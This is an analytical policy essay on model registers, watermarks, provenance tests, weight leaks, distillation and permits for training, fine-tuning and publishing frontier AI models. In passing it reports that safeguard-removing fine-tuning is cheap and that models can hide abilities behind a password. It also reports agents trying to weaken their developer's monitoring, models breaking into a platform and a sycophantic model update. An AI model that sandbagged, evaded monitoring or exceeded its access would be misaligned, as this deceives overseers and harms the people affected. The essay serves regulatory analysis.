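The rule that produces four entries is the most useful for a register like Canada's, because it gives each entry one responsible holder. The developer is responsible for two entries and each partner for one. The register should still include all seven hashes, with the three quantised files listed under the chat model's entry. An inspector who finds any of the seven files can then look up its hash to learn who is responsible for it.

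The register would also need a field naming the model from which each model was derived. If the developer later found a dangerous flaw in the base model, officials could use this field to find the partners' versions, which might have the same flaw. A gun register does not need this field because guns are not derived from other guns.

If a user quantises or fine-tunes the chat version at home, the resulting file has an eighth hash that is not on the register. To recognise such copies, officials need an identifier that stays the same when the file changes.

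### Watermarks

A developer can place a watermark in a model's weights or in its behaviour. To mark the weights, the developer uses a secret key to select some of them and adjusts those slightly to form a pattern. Anyone with the key and the model file can later check for the pattern. To mark the behaviour, the developer trains the model to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions. Checking this mark requires only asking the model those questions, so an inspector can do it on a hosted service. Watermarks in AI-written text are different, because they show that a machine produced the text.

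Secret questions can provide very strong evidence. Suppose an unmarked model has a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to any one question. If the questions are independent, the probability that it matches at least eight out of ten is about 4×10^-15. Such a match shows that the model, or one it descends from, carries the developer's mark. It proves who placed the mark only if the developer deposited the questions and answers with the register beforehand. Otherwise, anyone could find some odd answers in a finished model and claim to have planted them.

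Each model needs a large supply of secret questions. They become less useful as inspectors ask them, because whoever runs a suspect model sees each one. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, placed 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, without making it noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. The pairs, which researchers often call fingerprints, remained detectable after ordinary fine-tuning.

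Marks that survive ordinary use may still fail when someone tries to defeat them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery and colleagues, 2025) tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes against someone who runs a model and is trying to avoid identification. The checks failed, and the models remained useful. A watermark can therefore help an honest company show where its model came from, and can expose a careless copier, but a missing mark is poor evidence that a model is not a copy.

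Each kind of watermark needs its own test against quantisation, which rounds the model's weights. A pattern of very small adjustments to the weights may disappear in the rounding, while a learned answer is more likely to survive because it depends on many weights at once. A regulator that accepts watermarks should ask developers for detection rates on the quantised formats people use, as well as on the original file.

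### A different watermark for each recipient

A developer that gives weights to a limited number of partners can mark each partner's copy with a different set of secret questions or a different pattern, and record which partner received which mark. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the developer tests it for every recorded mark and finds the partner whose mark matches.

This serves most of the purpose of a gun's serial number, because it distinguishes copies that otherwise behave alike. As with a gun trace, a match only gives investigators a starting point. It shows which partner's copy was the source, but a thief or an employee may have passed it on.

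More recipients also mean more chances of a false match. If the test for one mark gives a false match once in 10,000 tries, testing a file against 200 partners' marks raises the chance of at least one false match to about 2%. An innocent partner could lose its access as a result, so the developer should set a much stricter standard for each mark, which it can do by using enough secret questions.

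Each marked copy has a different hash, so the register must either record every hash or record the model once and leave the list of copies with the developer. The second option resembles the way American gun dealers keep their own sales records. Either way, marking copies works only while the developer controls distribution, because everyone who downloads publicly released weights receives the same file with the same mark.

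### Fingerprints and tests of shared descent

A fingerprint requires no preparation by the developer, so it suits models already in circulation. One kind relies on a model's starting weights, which developers normally set to random numbers before training adjusts them. Two models that started from different random numbers end up with unrelated arrangements of weights, even if they can do the same things. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

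Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They measure how similar two models' weights are, then shuffle the internal units of one model in a way that does not affect its behaviour and measure again. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones, and the probability that it beats all of 999 shuffled versions is one in 1,000. The test does not require knowing either model's training data.

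Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every pair with shared descent, including those with fine-tuned models. A second version works on models with different designs but doesn't give exact probabilities. It detected that Meta had made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B. Quantised copies should be easier for such tests to identify than heavily retrained ones, because rounding leaves each weight near its original value.

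Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report similar success in *AWM*, which compares large blocks of weights. Their method classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models without an error, and the related pairs included models that had undergone very long further training. But 90 unrelated pairs are too few for a regulator, because the true error rate on such pairs could still be as high as about 3%. To be reasonably confident that it is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 unrelated pairs without an error.

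Both methods need the weights, which an inspector won't have if the suspect model is available only as a hosted service. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the models' outputs instead. They ask the suspect model and its possible parent to continue the same pieces of text, count how often the two agree, and compare the result with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. In tests on more than 600 models, they found 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of the models they flagged were derived. The largest model tested had about four billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

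A third method uses the order of the training data. Models tend to predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. A developer that shuffled its data at random can check whether a suspect model shows this pattern on the developer's data. An unrelated model should not, because the order was random. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. In all but six cases, chance would have produced such a strong result less than once in 100 million tries. The test only works if the developer kept a record of the order, so a register could require developers to keep one.

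A positive result from any of these tests shows that two models are related, but not which came first, whether both descend from a third, or whether anyone broke the law. Most fine-tuned versions of open models are lawful. Dated register entries would help establish which model came first, because a model whose hash was on the register in March cannot descend from one trained in June. The tests that compare weights also do not detect distillation, in which the new model never contains the old one's weights.

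### Screening a million models

Suppose a regulator wants to check a public download site that hosts 1,000,000 models. Hugging Face, the largest such site, passed that number in 2024. Fifty of the models are unlawful copies of one restricted model. The regulator's descent test detects 95% of copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of other models.

The test finds 95% of the 50 copies, or about 48, and misses two or three. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,950 models, which is about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,050 flagged models, fewer than one in 20 is an unlawful copy. Investigating them all at an hour each would take one person about six months. Removing every flagged model automatically would take down about 21 models that are not copies for each unlawful copy.

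The problem arises because the copies are rare. If there were 5,000 copies among the million models, the same test would produce about 4,750 correct alarms and 995 false ones, so about 83% would be correct. For the same reason, the 90–95% figure from Nikolić and colleagues does not apply to a real search, in which related models could be far rarer than in their tests.

Searching for more models produces more false matches. If the regulator compared each of the million files with 100 restricted models instead of one, it would make 100 million comparisons, and an error rate of 0.1% per comparison would produce about 100,000 false matches. To expect only one false match, the regulator would need an error rate of one in 100 million. The test based on the order of training data reached that level of evidence in most of its trials, though on much smaller models.

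The regulator can reduce the work by doing the checks in stages. It would first compare hashes, which identify exact copies with almost no effort and no false alarms. It would then run the descent test on the remaining files, and a second test on the files flagged by the descent test. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the descent test's, about 45 of the 48 copies would remain flagged, along with only one false alarm.

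Real tests are unlikely to be that independent. Two models that share an unusual design or much of the same training data could falsely match on both tests. The regulator should therefore choose tests that rely on different evidence, such as one that compares weights and one that uses secret questions, and measure how often they give the same wrong result. A person would still have to check the remaining matches against the register before any model is taken down, because some may belong to partners permitted to hold a copy.

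## What copying does to a register of models

When someone in Canada sells a registered gun, they no longer have it. The Registrar cancels the seller's certificate and issues one to the buyer, so the register still has one entry for one gun. If a thief takes the gun, the owner can see that it is missing. If the owner is no longer licensed, the police can collect the gun.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Suppose a register lists four holders of a model, the developer and three partners. An employee of one partner posts a copy online, and a thousand people download it in a day. An inspector who then visited the four registered holders would find that each still had the model and that every entry was correct. Nothing in the register would show that a thousand other people had it.

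### Judging the register's tasks one by one

A gun register helps officials count and locate guns, record transfers, trace recovered guns and take guns back. How much of this works for a model depends mainly on how widely the developer has shared the weights.

| Task | Weights held by one developer | Weights shared with a few partners | Weights published openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Approved sites are countable; copies change with demand | Partners are countable, but not the copies each makes | Impossible |
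| Locate | Inspectors can visit the approved sites | Depends on honest reports from partners | Only public download sites are visible |
| Transfer | Works only if the seller deletes its own copies | Adds a holder without removing one | Nobody records it |
| Trace | Access logs may point to an employee | A separate mark in each copy can point to a partner | Tests may identify the original developer, but not who altered or used a copy |
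| Recall | The developer can switch the model off | Every partner must delete every copy | Download sites can remove files, but private copies remain |

Even a developer that shares its weights with nobody keeps many copies of them, because a hosted model runs on many servers. The developer adds and removes copies as demand changes, so a register of individual copies would soon be out of date. The register should instead list the sites where the developer may keep the weights, much as Canadian law ties a restricted gun to an approved address.

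Theft is harder to deal with because the developer still has the original after a thief copies it, so the developer has to catch the copy as it leaves. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At four bits per weight, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in just over three hours. If the storage system could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 140 days. A limit like this does far more to prevent theft than a register entry does, which is another reason to make weight security part of the licence.

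When a developer gives weights to a partner, both have a copy, so the register should add the partner and keep the developer's entry. Removing a partner is harder. A company whose contract has ended can show an inspector that it wiped a particular disk, but it cannot prove that it has no other copy. The register should therefore keep former partners listed, in case a leak comes from a copy that one of them kept. The same problem arises when a developer sells a model outright, and the rules would need to settle whether the seller may keep a copy.

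### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers, government officials and members of civil society groups whose applications it approved. Within days, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), a user called "llamanon" had posted two versions on the forum 4chan. The user shared them as torrents, which let downloaders pass a file directly to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

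"Llamanon" was a pseudonym, and the leak did not reveal who was behind it. Futurism thought the source was most likely someone Meta had given early access. A list of approved recipients would have narrowed the search to that group, and marking each recipient's copy differently might have narrowed it to a single recipient.

On 20 March, Meta (2023) tried to get copies taken down by sending a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub applied it to 403 linked projects. Eleven days later, in a counter-notice reproduced on GitHub (2023), someone denied that one of the removed projects, llama-dl, infringed any copyright. Whether copyright covers a model's weights is open to argument, because a computer sets their values and copyright normally protects human authorship. A law against hosting restricted models would give platforms a firmer reason to remove them.

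The takedowns did not stop the model from spreading. In June Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta that LLaMA was now available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track the model's distribution and use. A register of recipients would have shown how many researchers Meta had approved, but it could not have tracked the model's distribution and use, because most of the people using the model by then had never dealt with Meta.

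The leak did not change Meta's policy either. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research practices, and Meta went on to publish the weights of later Llama models.

### The Mistral leak of 2024

The French developer Mistral had put a watermark in the copy of its own model that leaked. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried it found it surprisingly good and noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized".

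Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built the model by further training Meta's Llama 2.

Mistral had therefore traced the leak to an employee of a customer, although Mensch named neither. He mentioned the watermark but did not explain how the company had found the source, so it is unclear whether the watermark helped. Mistral had only a few early customers, and ordinary enquiries might have been enough.

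The model kept spreading after its source was found. Within days, somebody had turned the quantised files into an unquantised version, which would have had a different hash. Mensch suggested in a comment on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not ask for the model's removal. Mistral may have had little to lose from an old model, although The Decoder reports that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the company's strongest open model at the time.

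According to RAND, a model that was among the best of its day has leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice. This count includes only leaks that became public.

### Thefts and leaks in 2025 and 2026

The breaches that AI companies confirmed in 2026 mostly involved source code or unauthorised access rather than weights. This is only weak evidence that weights are safe, since a careful thief would leave no evidence for the company to find.

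On 31 March Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. The leak did not include the weights of the Claude models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake by its own staff, according to Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026). Anthropic's request to take down copies appeared on GitHub the next day.

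In May the hacking group TeamPCP stole 450 code repositories from Mistral and offered them for about $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the files total about five gigabytes and include code for training and fine-tuning models. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists training data as well. Mistral confirmed that attackers had tampered with one of its software kits, but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. Five gigabytes could hold a small model but not a frontier one, because a trillion weights need 500 gigabytes even at four bits each.

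Mistral knew that TeamPCP had the files, because TeamPCP was advertising them, but this did not get them back. In September, Mistral code was on sale again. The company denied a second breach, and Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code looked a lot like the code from May. A thief has to steal two guns to sell two, but can sell one stolen file any number of times, so a new sale does not show whether anyone has broken in again.

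Outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos that spring. Fortune (2026) reported the incident in April and quoted a source who blamed a group from a forum on the chat service Discord. The failure was serious because the developer had restricted access to the model over its hacking abilities. But a provider can close an intruder's account and fix the security hole, which leaves the intruder without the model.

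False or doubtful claims of a leak are another problem. In *numbat*, the anonymous Hugging Face user burner22 claims to have obtained a partly trained Anthropic model. The claim is unverified, and the user's file list includes only the first of 772 parts of the weights. A register that held hashes only of finished models would not help check it. Developers could also confidentially deposit hashes of the copies they save during training. A match would confirm a leak within minutes, though the lack of one would prove little because a thief could have converted the file.

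### Open-weight models and home-made guns

No one can list all the holders of a model that anyone can download. IISD, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to trace.

There are already far more copies and derivatives of AI models than a register could follow. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed one billion downloads. That September, the Chinese company Alibaba reported more than 600 million downloads and 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, too many derivatives for any agency to examine by hand. These are the developers' own figures and will have grown since.

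Download totals are also a poor guide to how many copies exist. The true number could be well below the total, because one company's automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times and delete it after each use, or well above it, because nobody counts copies that people receive by torrent or from a colleague's drive.

These models are also close to the frontier. In AISI's 2026 hacking tests, the best of them were roughly four to seven months behind closed models. Researchers told CBS News (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*) that China's enthusiasm for open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

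The closest problem in gun control to the copying of models is home-made guns without serial numbers, but someone still has to make each gun. The novice in the Supreme Court case took 21 minutes to assemble a pistol from a kit. At that speed, 1,000 pistols would take 350 hours and 1,000 kits. Police also recover some of these guns, which reduces the number in circulation.

Copies of a model can multiply much faster. If everyone who has a 1.4-terabyte model keeps passing it to one new person at a time over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the number of copies doubles about every three hours, and one copy becomes 1,024 in about 31 hours. Real downloads are often slower, but the only material each new holder needs is storage space. Seizing one copy leaves all the others in use.

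The design file for a printed gun spreads just as easily, but it is harmless until somebody prints the parts. A weights file also needs hardware before anyone can use it. Holding 1.4 terabytes in memory takes at least ten data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each, far more than most private users own, so chips are a possible point of control for the largest models. The need for hardware restricts models less than it restricts home-made guns, because a user can rent the chips by the hour, reuse them for any number of models, or choose a smaller model that runs on a laptop.

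### Distillation passes on abilities without the weights

A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining a copy. To distil a hosted model, the rival opens accounts with the provider, or buys access through resellers, and sends large numbers of questions and tasks. It saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to imitate the rest. The new model has its own weights and may have a different design. It would get its own entry on a register, with nothing in the file to connect it to the model that supplied the answers.

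In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. It alleged that they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

In April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, circulated a memo accusing Chinese labs of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to the newsletter This Week in Startups, the White House later said Kimi K3 was built on stolen intellectual property. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

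Ten days after the agencies' accusation, Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere use it and it is not illegal in itself. The American companies complain that their terms of service forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

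An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A rough calculation supports the second view. If the average answer in Anthropic's case was 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, nearly 500 times as many. The developers must have obtained most of their training text elsewhere, and they still needed chips and skilled engineers. But the comparison understates the value of the answers, because developers tend to use them late in training to teach difficult skills such as programming. Anthropic's figure also covers only the activity it detected on its own service. A better test would be whether the gap widens if American companies manage to block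 most distillation.

Copying will be difficult to block. Martindale suggests that providers may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily, but that rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. A register could require developers to declare which models' outputs they trained on. Honest declarations would help officials find models that might have inherited a fault, but a company that had broken a provider's terms would have a strong reason not to answer. The provider's account records are better evidence, and Anthropic's allegation relied on activity it had seen on its own service.

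### What a register can still do

A register can still show which organisation is responsible for a model after the weights have spread. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a published model, they need to know who made it, what tests the developer ran and which registered models descend from it. The register covers only derivatives that their makers have registered, so it misses an anonymous user's altered copy. A government may also have little power over a developer abroad.

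Hosting platforms could use the register to check uploads. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that each duty should fall on whoever can still prevent the harm. Buytaert would make model developers responsible for testing and release decisions, and distributors for checking where a file came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. Under such a rule, a platform would screen each upload against a list of restricted models.

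Platforms and identifiable uploaders respond to legal pressure. After a firm representing Meta sent a legal notice in 2026, the Heretic Free Software Project removed its derivatives of Llama models from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon. The removal did not affect copies that other people had already downloaded. Platforms can also be attacked. In 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, This Week in Startups reports. A platform should therefore hold only the hashes it needs for checking, and never the confidential parts of a register.

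After a leak, the list of current and former holders would help investigators find the source, especially if each partner's copy carried its own mark. The partner responsible could lose its access or pay damages. These penalties would come too late to contain the model, but they would give other partners a stronger reason to guard their copies.

The register could also mark a model as stolen, as police databases do with guns. A cloud company that found the file on a customer's server, or a business that had downloaded it in good faith, would then know not to run it. Listing the model quickly matters because platforms can limit a leak most in the first hours, before many people have the file. The listing would also become less useful over time. If open-weight models continue to trail frontier models by four to seven months, anyone who wanted the leaked model's abilities could soon download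 something similar legally.

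## Writing separate permits for training, fine-tuning and release

A register cannot bring back a model that has spread, so officials need to make the most important decisions before anyone copies the weights. Licensing the developer settles some of them, because the checks show whether the company guards its weights and employs trustworthy people. But a licensed company might train a model in a locked data centre one month and post the weights publicly the next, and checks on the company cannot show whether both steps are safe for that particular model. Canadian law similarly lets a target shooter with a licence and a certificate own a restricted rifle, but requires a further authorization to take it to a gunsmith.

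### Permission to develop and permission to deploy

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues distinguished between requiring permission to deploy a frontier model widely, much as governments do before a company sells a new medicine, and requiring permission to develop one. They thought that controlling deployment alone might come too late, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. It is also hard to say when deployment begins, because developers pay people to test new models and let staff use them before any public launch. Some models may never go on sale, because a company could instead sell the inventions they produce.

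Governments seldom require permission at the research stage, but there are precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous microbes or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. For AI, permission to develop a model could depend on protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve such controls for activities that could cause large-scale harm. They called permission to train and permission to release "licences", though permission for one particular model is a permit in the sense used in gun law.

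Separate permits for development and deployment would still leave deployment too broad a category. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both letting customers query a model on a server and letting anyone download its weights. It excludes use by employees and access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Such a broad definition does little harm in a transparency law, but a permit law needs narrower ones because evidence that a model is safe to host does not show that its weights are safe to publish.

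### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would instead require a developer to get a training licence before training a model with more than 10^25 operations, which is also the European Union's threshold. The developer would have to submit detailed plans for managing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including procedures for shutting it down if the risk proved unacceptable.

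The compute licence would require cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 operations per second to track their hardware and check their customers. This could expose training runs that developers had not declared.

Developers who want to build on a licensed model would need an application licence and have to declare their intended purposes and sectors. This is meant to stop a company from getting a general-purpose model approved for one narrow sector and then selling it in others. The application licence would also cover modifications. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled an existing licence and the model's abilities had not grown significantly, though the developer would still need any approval that its sector requires.

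Only the compute licence works much like a gun dealer's licence, because it is issued to a business and covers everything that passes through that business. The other two are like permits, because they depend on a model and what the holder plans to do with it.

The rule on automatic approval could let through fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Such fine-tuning may add no new ability, because the model could already do the dangerous task, so the change could pass as an insignificant upgrade. The test should also cover whether the safeguards still work.

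ControlAI does not propose a separate permission for publishing weights. The requirement for shutdown procedures might rule publication out, because nobody can shut down a model once strangers have its weights, but a developer should not have to infer that.

The regulator could also enforce outright bans, even on models below the thresholds. One ban would stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, it would forbid distillation, which developers everywhere use. The version of ControlAI's proposal for governments in general would let the regulator withdraw the licences of a developer that broke a ban, prosecute it and delete its systems. Deletion could destroy evidence, so a regulator that revokes a permit should first order the company to seal the weights. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Lieu in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch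 Bill...* (2026) would make companies preserve a model's weights after certain incidents so that investigators could find out what happened.

ControlAI has since drafted a British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, that emphasises bans. One clause would make ministers prescribe precautions for training and fine-tuning, to stop developers from making their models better at skills such as hacking and manipulation. Ignoring the precautions would be an offence, but that clause does not require developers to apply for anything first. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

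### Approval in stages, as for aircraft and medicines

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a more detailed, five-phase process for approving a single model. A federal agency must give its approval at the end of each of the first four phases.

In the first phase, the developer reports how much compute it plans to use, and normally only models above 10^26 operations continue past this phase. The developer then applies for a Training Authorization. In the application, it describes the model's design and training data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres, and predicts how well the model will perform at several points during training.

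Inspectors compare these predictions with the results as training proceeds. If a model already matches the best existing models a third of the way through training and looks likely to improve much further, the agency may pause the run. A developer therefore risks a delay if it underestimates its model's capabilities, and pays for unnecessary security if it overestimates them.

During training, the agency and the developer also agree on a list of requirements for the finished model, called the certification basis, and on experiments to show that the model meets them. In the fourth phase, the developer runs the experiments and the agency repeats a sample of them. If the results satisfy the agency, it issues a deployment card that states where and how the developer may use the model. After release, the developer reports incidents, accepts inspections, retests the model periodically and notifies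 the agency when it plans to fine-tune the model to fix a safety problem.

The certification basis comes from aviation. Under American rules, for example, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet up during take-off. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because of its unusual design. Testing in stages comes from drug regulation, where a company needs approval for each phase of its clinical trials. The trials can take years because each phase builds on the last. Training a frontier model usually takes a few months, so in *Certified Safe* the two sides plan the final tests while the model is still in training.

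AI has no equivalent of the 1.2% rule. Engineers know what an aircraft has to do to take off safely, but nobody can yet list everything a general-purpose model must be unable to do. *Certified Safe* rates this as a "deep" problem, meaning that staged approval cannot succeed without much more research on it. Another deep problem is that compute thresholds become less useful as algorithms improve. By Anthropic's compute figures, most of its 2026 Claude models would normally have left the process after the first phase.

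Tests can also mislead. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only in the laboratory, and a developer could train a model to hide an ability unless the user enters a password. The agency also has to make sure that the model it tested is the one the company releases. Anyone who has the model file could check this by comparing its hash with the one on the register. For a hosted model, an inspector would need access to the company's servers.

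Full approval at every stage would be excessive for most models. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets separate requirements for training and deployment, based on whether a model is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model strong in two of these needs only registration before training, but national authorities must approve a safety case and outside audits before deployment. A model strong in all three also needs approval before training. Most of the review therefore happens when officials have a finished model to test, though the system relies on the developer to predict the model's strengths before training.

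### One model, six permits

Suppose a licensed developer plans to train a model with 2×10^26 operations. The developer wants to use the model internally, sell hosted access, let customers fine-tune it, give the weights to one partner and eventually publish them. The table shows how six permits might work.

| Activity | Who applies | Evidence due | Who could see a breach | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
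| Training | Developer | Planned compute, predicted abilities, security of the site | The data centre or cloud company | Yes, by stopping the run and sealing saved copies, unless someone has stolen one |
| Internal use | Developer | Tests of the model working unsupervised; limits on the systems it can reach | Mainly the developer's own staff | The use can stop, but its effects may remain |
| Hosted release | Developer | Tests of abilities and safeguards; a plan for monitoring misuse | Customers and outside testers | Largely, by changing or withdrawing the model |
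| Fine-tuning by a customer | The provider, once for all routine jobs | How it screens jobs and tests the results | The provider | Yes, by deleting the altered version |
| Transfer of weights to a partner | Developer and partner | The partner's licence, security and intended use | The partner, and the developer if it can audit | Only if the partner deletes every copy |
| Open publication | Developer | Tests of the model without its safeguards | Anyone can see the publication, but nobody can see all later use | No |

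Training is the easiest activity to supervise because it is slow and takes a lot of hardware. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required operators to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need at least 23 days to train this model. The permit could name the site and set a maximum number of operations, and the developer would have to apply again before exceeding it.

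Internal use needs a permit from the day staff first give the model real work, which may be before training ends. OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had tried to weaken the company's monitoring, so a model can cause trouble without outside customers. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect a breach. *Certified Safe* lists covert internal use among the deep problems and recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. In the Volkswagen case, an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the defeat devices.

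In 2026 the United States began approving hosted releases without a law that provides for it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System...* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, describes the events. A presidential order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and told the government who they were. By 8 July the government had cleared a broad launch. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for such reviews but kept it secret.

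Officials can evidently decide quickly, since the restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted about 12 days. But outsiders cannot tell what evidence OpenAI supplied or what would have led to a refusal. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, fears that a president could use this power to favour a company or a political party. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. A permit law should also include published criteria and deadlines.

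The transfer to a partner needs two applicants because the developer knows what the model can do and the partner knows how it will store the weights. The permit should state whether the partner may fine-tune the model or pass it on, because the developer may not be able to detect either once the partner has the weights.

### Why fine-tuning is the hardest activity to permit

When a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers, the provider receives the training examples and can delete the fine-tuned model. A customer who already holds the weights can fine-tune the model without anyone else knowing.

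Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning can be very cheap. The cheapest attack in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) used ten training examples and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. It worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, as well as on the open-weight Llama 2. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes an experiment that undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. These models are now several years old, so the prices are out of date, but a small company could afford the work even if it cost a hundred times more for a current model.

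*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It adds that someone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them more laborious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. That is less reassuring when others share models with the safeguards already removed, because a user then only has to download one.

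Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Toh and Jain cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made a model less safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may reuse publicly available fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training. It examines 14 versions of two small open-weight models, but the sample deliberately included unsafe versions, so it cannot show how much safety a typical fine-tuned model loses.

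*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes from the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo that restricting weights is misdirected, because hosted models have the same weakness. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect an attack through its own fine-tuning service and cut off the customer, which is impossible with downloaded weights. They are right that the provider can cut off the customer, but it may not detect the attack. Ten harmful examples would be easy to miss among thousands of ordinary ones, and screening does not help when harmless data weakens the model's safeguards. A permit for hosted fine-tuning should therefore require the provider to repeat its safety tests on the altered model before the customer can use it.

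An agency could not examine every fine-tuning job, but a provider could hold one standing permit for routine jobs and apply separately for unusual ones, such as a security firm's request for a model that will test its clients' networks by attacking them. Canada already does this for target shooters, whose licence comes with permission to travel to approved ranges and who apply separately only for less common trips.

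A permit for private fine-tuning would mostly give prosecutors an extra charge after something had gone wrong. It could also cover far too many people, depending on how the law counts compute. Aguirre adds the operations used in fine-tuning to those used to train the original model. For a distilled model, he also adds the training of the larger model that supplied the answers. If a company trained one model with 1.1×10^26 operations and used its answers to train another with 3×10^25, the second would count as having used 1.4×10^26 operations. Counting this way would close the gap that distillation leaves in the FRONTIER Act. But it would also treat a student who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model as the developer of a new one, as would the literal reading of that bill.

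The law could avoid this by requiring a permit when someone publishes an altered model or sells access to it. Other people can see these acts, which also turn one person's experiment into a risk to the public. Some private misuse would escape the permit requirement, but an agency could not have detected it anyway. Developers and officials therefore have to consider, before a release, what private users might do with the weights.

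### A permit to publish weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month. Publication ends the developer's control for good, so permission to host a model should never include permission to publish it. The US government's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, so companies can publish weights, the one step they can't reverse, without a review.

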